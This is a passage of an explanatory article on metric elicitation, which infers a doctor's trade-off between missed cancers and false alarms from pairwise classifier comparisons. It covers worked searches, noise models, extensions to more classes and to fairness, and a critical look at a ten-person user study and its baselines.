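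### Why the score rises and then falls

For a linear score, the threshold rule implies a single peak. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that each score in a much wider family also has a single peak. In this family, more true positives and more true negatives are always better, and a mixture of two classifiers is never worse than the worse of the two.

If the doctor finds two classifiers on the curve acceptable, every mixture of them is acceptable too. The curve bulges outwards, so each classifier between the two has more true positives and more true negatives than some mixture, and must also be acceptable. So her score can't fall and then rise again between the two.

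The condition on mixtures excludes some preferences a doctor might reasonably hold. She may want a classifier either to find nearly every cancer, so that a negative result rules out the disease, or to raise almost no false alarms, so that a positive result justifies surgery. A compromise between the two might be useless to her. Her score would then have two peaks, and a search that assumes a single peak could stop at the lower one.

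### The search

Hiranandani and colleagues use the single peak to search for the best threshold. Their original version repeatedly halves the range of an angle whose cosine and sine are the two weights. The version below halves the range of the weight itself, as Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues do in *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation*.

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and mark five thresholds: the two ends, the midpoint and the two quarter points.
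2. Compute the confusion matrix of the classifier at each threshold.
3. Ask the doctor to compare each classifier with the next one, which takes four queries.
4. Keep the lower half of the interval if her favourite is one of the two lowest thresholds, the middle half if it is the midpoint, and the upper half if it is one of the two highest.
5. Repeat with the new interval until it is shorter than a chosen tolerance, then take its midpoint as the estimate of a0.

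The search does not need all four queries per round. If the score has a single peak, comparing the midpoint with its two neighbours is enough to determine which half to keep. If the doctor prefers the lower neighbour to the midpoint, the comparison with the upper neighbour is also unnecessary. The two outer comparisons are still useful as a check on her answers.

Her answers may also be inconsistent with a single peak, for example if she prefers both 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.5. Hiranandani then has the program assume that the score rises across the three thresholds, so the search moves upwards. For cancer, this default moves the search towards classifiers that miss more cases, so it would be safer to repeat the question.

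### A full run with a hidden weight of 0.2

Hiranandani and colleagues test the search on an artificial population in which each person has a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the probability of a positive is 1/(1 + e^(5x)). Half of the people are positive. Integrating over everyone whose probability is at least t gives, per 100 people,

TP = 50.07 + 10·ln(1 − t) and TN = 50.07 + 10·ln(t),

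except at thresholds very close to 0 or 1, where the classifier flags everyone or nobody.

Suppose a program simulates a doctor whose hidden a0 is 0.2, which means a cost ratio of 4. It prefers the classifier with the higher value of 0.2·TN + 0.8·TP. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search takes five rounds.

| Round | Thresholds shown | Favourite | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
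| 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.125, 0.188, 0.25, 0.313, 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.156, 0.188, 0.219, 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.156 to 0.219 |
| 5 | 0.156, 0.172, 0.188, 0.203, 0.219 | 0.203 | 0.188 to 0.219 |

The midpoint of the last interval is 0.203, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 3.9. The run took 20 queries, but eight would have been enough if the program had skipped those that could not affect the interval.

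The next table gives the figures behind these answers. The fourth column shows what a doctor would see if the display used whole numbers of people out of 100.

| Threshold | TP | TN | Rounded TP, TN | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00 | 0.00 | 50, 0 | 40.000 |
| 0.125 | 48.73 | 29.27 | 49, 29 | 44.840 |
| 0.156 | 48.37 | 31.50 | 48, 32 | 44.995 |
| 0.172 | 48.18 | 32.46 | 48, 32 | 45.036 |
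| 0.188 | 47.99 | 33.33 | 48, 33 | 45.058 |
| 0.203 | 47.80 | 34.13 | 48, 34 | 45.063 |
| 0.219 | 47.60 | 34.87 | 48, 35 | 45.053 |
| 0.25 | 47.19 | 36.20 | 47, 36 | 44.993 |
| 0.313 | 46.32 | 38.44 | 46, 38 | 44.743 |
| 0.375 | 45.37 | 40.26 | 45, 40 | 44.345 |
| 0.5 | 43.14 | 43.14 | 43, 43 | 43.136 |
| 0.75 | 36.20 | 47.19 | 36, 47 | 38.401 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 50.00 | 0, 50 | 10.000 |

In the last round, the first two classifiers look identical after rounding. In each of the other three pairs, both classifiers find 48 cancers and one clears an extra healthy person, so the choice is obvious and reveals nothing about her weight.

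Rounding can cause a wrong choice even earlier in the search. In round 2, the doctor compares thresholds 0.125 and 0.25. On the exact figures, 0.25 is better, with a score of 44.99 against 44.84. But if she applies her weight perfectly to the rounded figures, she gets 45.0 for 0.125 and 44.8 for 0.25, so she chooses the wrong classifier. The search then keeps the interval from 0 to 0.25 instead of 0.125 to 0.375.

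Showing results out of 10,000 removes the rounding problem but leaves a very hard question. The classifier at 0.188 finds 4,799 cancers and clears 3,333 healthy people, and the one at 0.203 finds 4,780 and clears 3,413. To answer correctly, the doctor has to notice that the second clears about 4.1 more healthy people for each additional cancer it misses, slightly more than her limit of 4.

The search can also fail when the test set is small. Only about 1% of people have a probability between these two thresholds, so in a test set of 300 the classifiers would differ on about three patients. The curve then has flat steps where the search can get stuck. Hiranandani and colleagues tested the search on 569 breast cancer cases and on the 19,020 cases in the MAGIC dataset, using 28 hidden metrics and a program that answered without error. At a tolerance of 0.05 radians, the search missed the hidden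 metric 43% of the time on the breast cancer data and 14% on MAGIC. At 0.11 radians, the miss rates fell to 7% and zero, but with another setting of the underlying model they were still 43% and 7%. Even 0.11 radians is a generous tolerance, since for a doctor with a cost ratio of 4 it accepts any estimate between 2.7 and 7.4.

### What careless answers cost

Hiranandani and colleagues allow the doctor to answer wrongly only when the two scores differ by less than a fixed amount, ε_Ω. The error in the estimated weights is then at most

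√2·ε + (2/k₀)·√(2·k₁·ε_Ω),

where ε is the tolerance of the search, and k₀ and k₁ are lower and upper limits on how densely patients are spread around the best threshold.

Reducing the first term takes few queries. Each round halves the interval, so doubling the precision takes four more queries. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can beat this rate under their assumptions.

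The second term depends on the doctor, and more rounds don't reduce it. It contains a square root because the score is almost flat near its peak. In the artificial population, a threshold that is off by a distance δ lowers the score by about 31·δ² points per 100 people, so one that is off by 0.126 lowers it by only half a point. If the doctor can't see differences smaller than that, classifiers that far from the peak look as good to her as the best one. She would have to be four times as careful to halve the distance to 0.063, and a hundred times as careful to reduce it to a tenth.

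The noise model allows answers that lead to very different estimates of the cost ratio. Suppose a doctor with a ratio of 4 chooses the classifier with fewer misses whenever the scores differ by less than half a point. After five rounds, her answers give an estimate of 0.078, or a ratio of 11.8. If she instead chooses the one with fewer false alarms in those cases, the estimate is 0.359, or a ratio of 1.8.

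Both searches also end at thresholds whose scores are more than half a point below the best. The proof assumes this can't happen, but late in the search the doctor compares neighbouring thresholds, whose scores can be almost equal even when both are well below the best. Both results still satisfy the bound because its constants are loose.

An error that the noise model excludes can do more damage. If the doctor misreads the first display and prefers 0.5 to both 0.25 and 0.75, the search keeps the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 and no longer tests values below 0.25. Even if every later answer is correct, the estimate will be 0.266, or a ratio of 2.8. One warning sign is that the search moves towards the same end of the interval in every later round. The builder can then ask again about the pair that set that end.

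### Pairs that are further apart

The search compares neighbouring thresholds because it assumes only that the score has a single peak. If the builder assumes the score is linear, each answer gives a tighter bound, and the builder can choose pairs that are easier to judge.

Two classifiers tie when a0 equals the difference in their true positives divided by the sum of that difference and the difference in their true negatives. For thresholds 0.25 and 0.5, this is 4.05/(4.05 + 6.93), or 0.37. A doctor who prefers the 0.25 classifier therefore has an a0 below 0.37, but the search only places it below 0.5.

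The builder can also start with the cost ratio to test and look for a pair of classifiers that tests it. The last rounds of the search tested whether the doctor's cost ratio was above or below 4, using classifiers that differed by a fraction of a cancer per 100 people. But a pair with thresholds of 10% and 33% tests almost exactly the same thing with a larger difference. Out of 100 people, the 10% threshold finds 49 cancers and clears 27 healthy people, while the 33% threshold finds 46 and clears 39. The doctor then decides whether finding three more cancers is worth 12 more false alarms.

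Such pairs also reduce the effect of carelessness. The difference between the two scores is the distance between a0 and the tie, multiplied by the sum of the differences in true positives and true negatives. That sum is 15 for this pair, so a doctor who can't notice a half-point difference answers wrongly only if her a0 is within 0.033 of the tie. With pairs at least this far apart, a doctor whose ratio is 4 might appear to have a ratio from about 3.3 to 5, instead of from 1.8 to 11.8. One answer per round is also enough, because five pairs, each with its tie in the middle of the remaining range, narrow a0 to an interval of width 1/32, as the 20 queries did.

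The gain depends on the score being linear over a longer stretch of the curve. It also depends on the noise model, which assumes that a question's difficulty depends only on the difference between the scores. A doctor may find it harder to weigh three cancers against 12 false alarms than one against four, because more is at stake on both sides.

### Fitting a probability to each answer

A binary search treats every answer as correct. If a doctor answers each of eight decisive questions correctly 90% of the time, the chance that all eight answers are right is 43%. In their multiclass paper, Hiranandani and colleagues suggest an extension for unreliable experts, which is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. If the doctor sees each question three times and her errors are independent, each majority is right 97% of the time and all eight are right 80% of the time, but this takes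 24 questions. Repetition doesn't help if she misreads the display in the same way each time or remembers her earlier answer.

The alternative is a statistical model in which any answer may be wrong but large errors are unlikely. A common form gives the probability of choosing classifier h over h′ as

1/(1 + e^(−s·(φ(h) − φ(h′)))),

where s measures how reliably the doctor notices differences in the score φ. The program tries many combinations of a0 and s, and keeps the one that makes her actual answers most probable. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, name two models of this family, Bradley–Terry–Luce and Thurstone, as frequent assumptions in research on comparisons.

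Suppose s is 2 per point, so that the doctor notices a difference of half a point 73% of the time. She will then choose correctly 98% of the time between thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5, 58% of the time between 0.125 and 0.25, and 50.2% of the time between 0.188 and 0.203. Her answers in the last rounds of the search are therefore almost random, but the binary search still uses them to halve the interval. A fitted model gives them almost no influence.

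Fitting also lets later answers outweigh a mistaken one, and it gives the builder a range of plausible weights, which widens when the answers conflict. The program can use the current range to choose the next pair, as Srivastava and colleagues did with definitions of fairness.

But the formula may describe the doctor's errors badly. It treats a small advantage with no drawback like a small net advantage after a difficult trade-off, though people who read the display correctly rarely get the first kind wrong. Kitch and Shah cite earlier research showing that such models can be biased when their assumptions fail. That research proposes a weaker assumption, roughly that people choose an option more often the more clearly it is better than the other, without specifying the exact curve relating how much better it is to how often they choose it.

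### Scores that are ratios

Everything so far has assumed one exchange rate for the whole curve. With the F1 score, a common metric for rare classes, the rate depends on how good the classifier is. In shares of all patients, it equals

F1 = 2·TP/(1 + TP − TN).

If the best achievable value is τ, the line that touches the curve at the best classifier satisfies (2 − τ)·TP + τ·TN = τ. Near that point, the doctor behaves as if she had a linear score with a0 = τ/2.

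In the artificial population, the best F1 is 0.865. A search with a doctor who judges by F1 ends at a threshold of half that, 0.432, from which the builder would infer a cost ratio of 1.3. The threshold is right for this classifier because F1 also has a single peak, but the ratio doesn't carry over to other classifiers. For a harder disease, on which the best F1 is only 0.4, the same doctor would want a threshold of 0.2. A builder who reused the ratio of 1.3 would set the threshold at 0.432 and miss cancers the doctor wanted to find.

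To recover the whole formula, Hiranandani and colleagues search for the worst classifier as well as the best. The worst classifiers lie on the lower edge of the achievable region and flag only the patients least likely to have cancer. Each search yields a set of equations with one unknown left. The program tries values of that unknown from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the value that makes the two solutions agree best across 2,000 confusion matrices.

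This only doubles the number of queries, but in half of them the doctor has to say which of two absurd classifiers is worse. She has never had to make such a choice, and her answers may have little to do with how she judges useful classifiers. The first search is enough if the builder knows that the score is in the F-measure family and needs to learn only how it balances misses against false alarms.

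The recovered coefficients can also be misleading. In one test on MAGIC, the true formula gave true positives a weight of 0.8 and true negatives 0.2 in the numerator, and the procedure returned 0.23 and 0.77. The denominator also changed, and the two formulas still gave roughly proportional scores along the curve. The recovered formula would therefore rank classifiers on that curve fairly well, but anyone who read its weights as priorities would get them backwards.

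### More than two classes

With several classes, the simplest score gives each class a weight for the cases that the classifier gets right. The builder can find these weights by comparing two classes at a time. To compare melanoma with harmless moles, the builder shows the doctor classifiers that label every patient as one or the other, even patients who have a wart. The search then runs as before and gives the ratio of the two weights. With k classes, the search has to run k − 1 times.

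A fuller score gives each kind of confusion its own weight, so mistaking a melanoma for a mole can count more than mistaking it for another cancer. The search along the edge is no longer reliable, because the edge may now have flat parts, where one set of weights has many best classifiers. Hiranandani and colleagues instead search the surface of a ball of achievable classifiers centred on one that guesses at random. Each set of weights has its own single best point on that surface. The search adjusts one angle at a time, holding the others fixed, and goes through all the angles twice.

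The table shows the number of queries at a tolerance of 0.01. The figures for three and four classes come from the paper's experiments, and those for ten classes follow from the same formulas.

| Classes | Queries, one weight per class | Kinds of error | Queries, one weight per kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 6 | 320 |
| 4 | 84 | 12 | 704 |
| 10 | 252 | 90 | 5,696 |

320 queries are too many to ask of a doctor, so using the fuller score requires either a coarser tolerance or deciding in advance which errors count the same. The queries are also hard to answer, because every classifier in the ball is a variation on random guessing. Careless answers do more harm when the ball is small, because its classifiers all have similar scores. The error bound reflects this by dividing the noise level by the ball's radius.

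The simpler score gives misleading weights if the doctor cares which mistake the classifier makes. As the threshold between melanoma and mole moves, patients with other cancers also move from one label to the other. She may mind very much if the classifier labels their cancers as moles. The simpler score counts them as wrong either way, so the weight for melanoma also includes her concern for them.

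Sometimes nobody knows the form of the score, only that more correct answers are better. According to Hiranandani and colleagues, the simpler search can still give weights that approximate the doctor's trade-offs near her best classifier. These weights may be enough for a builder who wants to adjust an existing classifier, but the builder shouldn't use them to rank classifiers very different from it.

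### Differences between groups

A score that includes fairness must penalize a classifier for working better for one group of patients than for another. Hiranandani describes a method for scores that subtract a weighted sum of the absolute gaps between groups from a measure of overall performance. The doctor must see each group's rates separately. The absolute gap makes the score bend where the groups are equal, but the score is linear on either side, so binary searches can find the weights there. The method also finds how much overall performance the doctor would give up for a smaller gap. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights.

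If the score penalizes the absolute gap, every percentage point counts equally, so widening a gap from 2 to 4 points adds as much to the penalty as widening it from 20 to 22. Many people would consider the second change worse because it adds to an already large disadvantage. If the score penalizes the squared gap instead, the first change adds 12 units and the second adds 84. A builder who assumes absolute gaps and asks only about small ones will underestimate how strongly these people object to large ones.

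*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* extends the method to squared terms, which also matter when no groups are involved. For example, a score might penalise the squared miss rate and the squared false alarm rate equally. When both rates are 10%, a percentage point of either counts the same. When the miss rate is 20% and the false alarm rate is 5%, a point of misses counts four times as much as a point of false alarms. A linear search would find the ratio that holds near the doctor's favourite classifier and apply it everywhere.

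The quadratic method relies on a smooth curve being nearly straight over a short distance. It runs a linear search among classifiers close to random guessing, then repeats it around several other points, each shifted towards better results on one class. The change in the weights from one point to the next shows how the score curves. Comparisons reveal only the ratios of the weights at each point, not their size, so the program needs additional equations to combine the results.

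A quadratic score has five coefficients with two classes, nine with three, and 65 with ten. The number of queries is proportional to the number of coefficients, and the paper proves that this is close to the minimum. However, each local search compares very similar classifiers, which are the hardest for people to tell apart. The experiments used simulated experts, which have this difficulty only if someone programs it in.

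### Dropping the formula

Kitch and Shah's only assumption about the form of the score is that it never falls when one criterion improves and the others stay the same. They justify assuming so little with results on what happens when the usual assumptions are wrong. For some preferences that satisfy their condition, even the best linear model with added interactions can have an error of the same order as random guessing. A linear model can also reverse the importance of two criteria if some combinations are more common than others in the data. Non-linear preferences are not necessarily rare. In a kidney allocation study that Kitch and Shah cite, 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

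Their method uses scores instead of comparisons. Each evaluator rates an item on several criteria and then gives it an overall score, as hotel guests do when they rate the room, the location and their stay. The program looks for a function f that minimises

the average of (f(x) − y)² + λ times the average of (f(x) − g(x))²,

where x stands for the ratings on the criteria, y for the overall score and g for the closest linear function. If λ is very large, f has to be linear. If λ is zero, f can have any shape that never falls. The program fits the function with many values of λ to three quarters of the data and keeps the value that best predicts the remaining quarter.

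If the evaluators' preferences are linear, the new method does nearly as well as an ordinary linear fit. In simulations with two criteria where the overall score depended only on the weaker one, the linear fit had 1.2 times the error of the new method after 50 ratings and more than 13 times after 1,000. On hotel reviews, the new method reduced the part of the error that a better function could remove by up to 69%, but this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings.

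A builder could apply this to classifiers by having a doctor rate many of them out of ten. But the original reason for using comparisons was that people have no fixed scale for such ratings. The method treats changes in a person's scale as noise and averages them out, which takes many ratings. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N ratings and d criteria. Halving it takes four times as many ratings with two criteria, such as true positives and true negatives, and 64 times as many with the six kinds of error among three classes. A single doctor could not realistically supply that many ratings, though hotel guests could.

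The result is also a function instead of a cost ratio. It can rank classifiers and pick the best threshold on a curve, but a binary search can find that threshold with far fewer answers and doesn't require a linear score.

With one doctor and two classes, it is more practical to assume a linear score and test the assumption. The builder takes a pair where the doctor had a clear preference and makes both classifiers worse by the same amount, for example so that each finds four fewer cancers and clears two fewer healthy people per 100. A linear score ranks the new pair the same way as the old one. If the doctor now prefers the other classifier, and still does when the builder repeats the question, her exchange rate depends on how many errors there already are, and a single weight can't describe it.

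## A complete session with ten participants

Hiranandani and colleagues tested their search on computer programs with a hidden metric. Ali and colleagues had people answer the queries instead, in what they believe was the first implementation of metric elicitation. They presented it at a workshop on human-centred AI at NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference. Hiranandani describes the same study in more detail in his thesis, and an appendix to *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* also gives its ten results.

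### The data and the curve

The task was to diagnose cancer using the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which contains 699 samples with nine features each. About 35% of the samples are malignant. The researchers used half of the samples to train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of cancer. They tested it on the other half, moving the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.0001.

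That gives 10,001 thresholds, but about 350 test patients can produce at most about 351 different confusion matrices. Most neighbouring thresholds therefore flag the same people, so Hiranandani smoothed the curve to keep the search from getting stuck. To do this, he took the artificial population from his earlier experiments, whose curve has a simple formula, and adjusted its two parameters to fit the curve as closely as possible to the test results.

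Smoothing also has an advantage he does not mention. In the artificial population the probabilities are right by construction, so the best threshold on the smoothed curve equals the trade-off weight exactly. On the raw test data this holds only if the logistic regression's probabilities are right. It is unclear which curve the participants saw. Ali and colleagues write that the pairs came from the test data, but the appendix describes points on a sphere inside the achievable region. The reported weights are all multiples of 1/64, which fits a search that repeatedly halves a range of thresholds, as in the first two accounts.

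### What the participants did

The ten participants were between 25 and 28 years old, and each had a master's degree or doctorate or was in graduate school. Five knew nothing about machine learning, three were beginners and two had intermediate knowledge. Five reported no knowledge of healthcare, two reported some and three did not answer. Neither account describes any participant as a clinician.

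Each session took place over a video call, with the participant sharing their screen, and had three phases:

1. **Learning the display.** The participants read how a computer system can misjudge patients and saw two confusion matrices side by side, each drawn as both a flow chart and a bar chart adapted from Shen and colleagues. They answered questions that involved reading off numbers, comparing them and predicting what would happen to a new patient. They then chose between two systems, one of which had more misses and more false alarms than the other, so this practice question had a right answer.
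2. **The search.** The participants compared pairs of classifiers on the curve, and the program chose each new pair from their answers. It stopped when the range of possible weights was no wider than 0.05, which takes five rounds. Hiranandani says that each round needs at most three queries, which makes 15 in all, whereas the procedure printed by Ali and colleagues has four per round.
3. **The check.** The participants compared 15 more pairs, which the program drew at random. Nobody told them that the search was over. The researchers then counted how often the metric they had just inferred would have made the same choice as the participant.

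The practice question was which system the participants would prefer their doctor to use, so they were answering as patients, who may weigh errors differently from doctors. A doctor who runs a clinic also has to think about everyone waiting for a biopsy, including those whom false alarms have put ahead of others in the queue.

### The ten weights

The table groups the participants by their elicited weight. The fourth column gives the cost ratios at the two ends of the final search range, assuming every answer was correct.

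| Participants | Weight a0 | Cost ratio | Range of cost ratios | Check answers matched, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S6, S7 | 0.031 | 31 | 20 to 63 | 13, 15 |
| S1, S3, S9 | 0.125 | 7.0 | 6.1 to 8.1 | 13, 14, 14 |
| S2, S4, S10 | 0.141 | 6.1 | 5.4 to 7.0 | 15, 15, 13 |
| S5 | 0.328 | 2.0 | 1.9 to 2.2 | 11 |
| S8 | 0.359 | 1.8 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 13 |

Agreement ranged from 73% to 100% and was at least 87% for nine of the ten participants. Overall, the metrics matched 136 of 150 answers, or 91%.

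The stopping width of 0.05 applies to the weight, so the cost ratios are not equally precise for all participants. At the low end of the scale, a small change in the weight changes the ratio a lot, so "31 to 1" could mean anything from 20 to 63. The difference between ratios of 6.1 and 7.0 may come from one answer in the last round.

Six people may have ended up with almost the same ratio because the display showed whole numbers of patients out of 100, rather than because they agree. Suppose the classifier on the smoothed curve with a threshold of 50% makes five errors per 100 patients, which is plausible for this dataset. The number of missed cancers per 100 patients at a threshold t is then −3.6·ln(1 − t), which stays below 0.5 up to a threshold of about 13%. If the display rounds misses to the nearest whole number, it shows zero misses for every classifier up to that threshold. The classifier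 at 13% has the fewest false alarms among them, so it looks best to anyone who considers a miss more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. The search would then report a ratio of about 7 whether a person's true ratio is 4 or 50.

This would not explain the two participants at 31. Hiranandani does not give the parameters of the fitted curve, so readers can't check whether it happened to the other six. He does say that some pairs looked identical and others showed the same number of misses but different numbers of false alarms.

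### What the participants said afterwards

In the interviews after the session, everyone considered a missed cancer worse than a false alarm, but nobody could say with full confidence by how much. The participants agreed that comparing two confusion matrices was easier than naming a number.

This supports the choice of comparisons, but less strongly than it might, because the participants had just spent a whole session practising comparisons and had no practice at stating ratios. Even an uncertain guess, such as "maybe ten times", would also have been useful, because one could have tested whether the search predicted the participant's choices better than the guess did. Neither account reports any such guesses.

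The agreement about which error is worse may also be particular to cancer. *Unmet needs in cellulitis diagnosis* reports interviews with 25 health professionals about a test for cellulitis, a skin infection that doctors treat with antibiotics. Fourteen put the test's sensitivity first, nine put its specificity first and two had no clear preference. For such a disease, the people running a session can't assume that the cost ratio is above 1.

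Most of Ali and colleagues' participants said they preferred the classifier with fewer missed cancers. Some also considered false alarms, and one accepted more misses to avoid a very large number of them. Participants found it hardest to choose when one classifier had fewer misses and the other had fewer false alarms, or when the numbers were close.

The researchers noticed that people seemed to take longer over close pairs, but they did not time them. Hiranandani sees this as support for his noise model. The hesitation suggests that these pairs are hard, but it doesn't show that people answer them wrongly or that they answer every clear pair correctly, both of which the model assumes.

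After a few rounds, the participants tended to ignore the bar charts and look only at the flow charts. Some then compared just the misses and false alarms. Participants were uneasy with the practice questions about a new patient, possibly because the flow chart starts from the prediction while those questions start from the patient's true condition. Some who knew machine learning took "labelled high risk" to mean the patient really had cancer, since "label" is their usual word for the true class.

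### A checklist for the next designer

The thesis lists nine guidelines, and the workshop paper repeats five of them. The list below gives the guidelines in the order a designer would need them, with some added cautions.

1. Fit a smooth curve to the test results before the search, to avoid pairs of identical classifiers. Hiranandani says that his curve lies inside the achievable region. A least-squares fit doesn't guarantee this, so compare the curve with the measured points.
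2. Show results out of a larger number than 100. He suggests 10,000 or more, because a finer search needs finer numbers.
3. Before the first pair, describe what each error would cost a patient in money, distress and side effects. Some participants also wanted to know the stage of the cancer. Give everyone the same text, since a vivid paragraph about chemotherapy could change the answers.
4. Ask for a rough guess at the cost ratio and save it as a baseline. It is best to ask before the first pair, so that the pairs can't influence the guess.
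5. Use the flow chart without the bar chart. Put the numbers of sick and healthy patients on the left, where they stay the same for both classifiers, and the predictions on the right. Showing only misses and false alarms would simplify it further.
6. Let participants switch on the rates within each true class.
7. Write "predicted high risk" instead of "labelled high risk".
8. Record how long each answer takes.

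These suggestions come from ten interviews and from watching people use one interface. Nobody has tested whether a session that follows them gives better weights. The suggestion to drop the bar chart is the least certain, since people who stop looking at the chart late in a session may still have needed it earlier to learn the task.

### How much an agreement score of 87% means

Ali and colleagues say that without a baseline they can't tell how effective their method is. But one can calculate a baseline from the way they drew the check pairs.

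According to Hiranandani, both classifiers in a check pair came from a circle on the graph of true positives and true negatives. The circle's centre is a classifier that tosses a coin for each patient, and its radius is 0.1, or ten patients in 100. If the program chose the points evenly, the line from one classifier to the other is equally likely to run in any direction.

Each linear metric divides these directions into those that improve the score and those that lower it. Two metrics disagree only about directions that lie between their dividing lines, so

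probability of disagreement = angle between the two metrics / 180°.

The angle of a metric is the arctangent of its cost ratio. Accuracy has a ratio of 1 and an angle of 45°, while a ratio of 7 has an angle of 81.9°. The difference is 36.9°, so the two metrics disagree on 20.5% of pairs. Accuracy would therefore match the choices of a perfectly consistent participant with a 7 to 1 ratio about 80% of the time, even though it uses none of the participant's answers.

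An even simpler rule is to choose whichever classifier misses fewer cancers. Its angle is 90°, which is 8.1° from that of the 7 to 1 metric, so it would match the same person's choices about 95% of the time. The table gives both baselines for all the elicited ratios.

| Person's cost ratio | Match with accuracy | Match with "fewest misses" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 91% | 84% |
| 2.0 | 89% | 86% |
| 6.1 | 80% | 95% |
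| 7.0 | 80% | 95% |
| 31 | 76% | 99% |

If ten people had the elicited weights and answered with perfect consistency, choosing the more accurate classifier would match 81% of their answers on average, and choosing the one with the fewest misses would match 94%. The elicited metrics matched 91% of the real participants' answers. Real people make mistakes, which would lower the scores of the two simpler rules too, so this doesn't show that "fewest misses" would have beaten the elicited metrics. But the 91% isn't evidence that the search learned more about these people than their dislike of missed cancers. Ali and colleagues could settle the question by applying both rules to the answers they saved.

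The scores are high partly because many of the pairs were easy. If the directions are random, half of the pairs are dominated, meaning that one classifier has both more true positives and more true negatives than the other. Every sensible metric prefers the same classifier in these pairs. A participant who got them all right and guessed at random on the others would match the metric on 75% of pairs on average, compared with 73% for S5.

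Fifteen questions are also too few for a precise estimate. If 13 of 15 answers match, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from roughly 60% to 98%. Even a perfect score gives an interval from 78% to 100%, which includes the 80% rate for accuracy. With a perfectly consistent person who weights the two kinds of error 7 to 1, accuracy would match 13 or more answers in almost 40% of sessions.

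The check hardly distinguishes between the participants' own metrics either. Two people with ratios of 7 and 31 would disagree on only one random pair in 29, so most sessions would contain at most one such pair.

The classifiers in these pairs were also far worse than those in the search. If 35 of 100 patients are sick, the classifier on the circle that detects the most cancers finds 27 or 28 of the 35 and clears only half of the healthy patients. Someone's choice between two such systems may be weak evidence of which of two good ones they would want.

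The research group did use baselines in its simulations. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* compares how well several metrics reproduce a simulated expert's ranking of classifiers. On income data, a simple metric that weights all errors and fairness violations equally scored 0.986 out of 1 on a measure that emphasises the top of the ranking, but only 0.38 on a measure that counts how many pairs are in the right order and runs from −1 to 1. A high agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a crude metric would score on the same measure.

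### Choosing better check pairs

A better test would use pairs of classifiers on which the elicited metric and the baselines disagree. One can find these pairs using the cost ratio at which two classifiers tie. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* also calculates this ratio, for models that screen for opioid misuse.

For a participant with an elicited ratio of 7, half of the pairs should have a more sensitive classifier that raises fewer than 7 extra false alarms per additional cancer found, for example three or five. In the other half, it should raise more than 7, for example 10 or 20. The elicited metric then favors the more sensitive classifier in the first half and the stricter one in the second. Accuracy always favors the stricter one, and "fewest misses" always favors the more sensitive one, so each matches the elicited metric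 on only half of the pairs. With this design, 13 matches out of 15 would be impressive, since guessing would produce at least 13 only about once in 270 sessions.

The pairs should come from the region of the curve where the hospital would choose a threshold, and the classifiers should differ by several whole patients on each error. Pairs that tie very close to 7 are of little use, because even a careful person may answer them either way. A few dominated pairs are worth including to catch people who misread the display, but they shouldn't count toward the score.

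The participant's own guess, from the fourth item on the checklist, can be another baseline. If she guessed 20 and the search returned 7, her choices on pairs that tie at 10, 12 and 15 would show which number describes her choices better. Repeating some pairs can also show whether she gives the same answer again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated some choices between two kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks.

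All of these pairs test whether a metric predicts further choices on the same display. To test whether a doctor would be satisfied with a classifier built from her metric, one could train one classifier for her elicited ratio and another for her guess, then let her compare their decisions on new patients without knowing which is which.

### Later studies

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the study or any later user study of metric elicitation, with clinicians or anyone else. Hiranandani's thesis announced a larger study that would follow the guidelines, and the appendix to *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* said that further user studies were under way.

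The work that followed was mostly theoretical. In *Probabilistic Performance Metric Elicitation*, by Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, the program updates a set of beliefs about the metric after each answer instead of halving the range, so a wrong answer need not permanently rule out the true value. The same researchers proposed a different kind of question in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (2023), where the expert classifies individual examples and the program infers the metric from her decisions. The more recent experiments by Bhateja and colleagues and by Lopes de Souza and colleagues again used programs in place of people.

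Recruiting medical staff for a session of comparisons seems feasible, because medical staff have answered related questions before. In *Medical Staff and Resident Preferences for Using Deep Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2022) surveyed 39 medical staff and 318 residents in Shanghai about using AI to screen for eye disease, and in particular about how accurate they wanted it to be. The survey was a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose between described options.

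Some hospital teams already choose a model's threshold. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinical teams a table of several thresholds. For each threshold, the table gives the number of alerts, the share of alerts that are correct and the share of cases found. The team picks a threshold that performs well and produces no more alerts than the staff can handle.

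Such a choice is closer to practice than anything the ten participants did, but it doesn't directly give a cost ratio. A team that considers a missed case very serious may still choose a high threshold because it has only two nurses to follow up the alerts. The table also gives averages over all the patients flagged. If one alert in three is correct, the model raises two false alarms for each case it finds, but there are more false alarms per case among the patients just above the threshold, who have the lowest probabilities of those flagged. To estimate the team's cost ratio, one would have to ask the team about the patients between two neighbouring thresholds, and whether it would choose the same threshold with more staff.

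## Checking whether one expert's judgements are consistent

A program can compute a cost ratio from any set of answers, even if the doctor picked them at random. The person running the session therefore needs extra questions to judge how far to trust the ratio.

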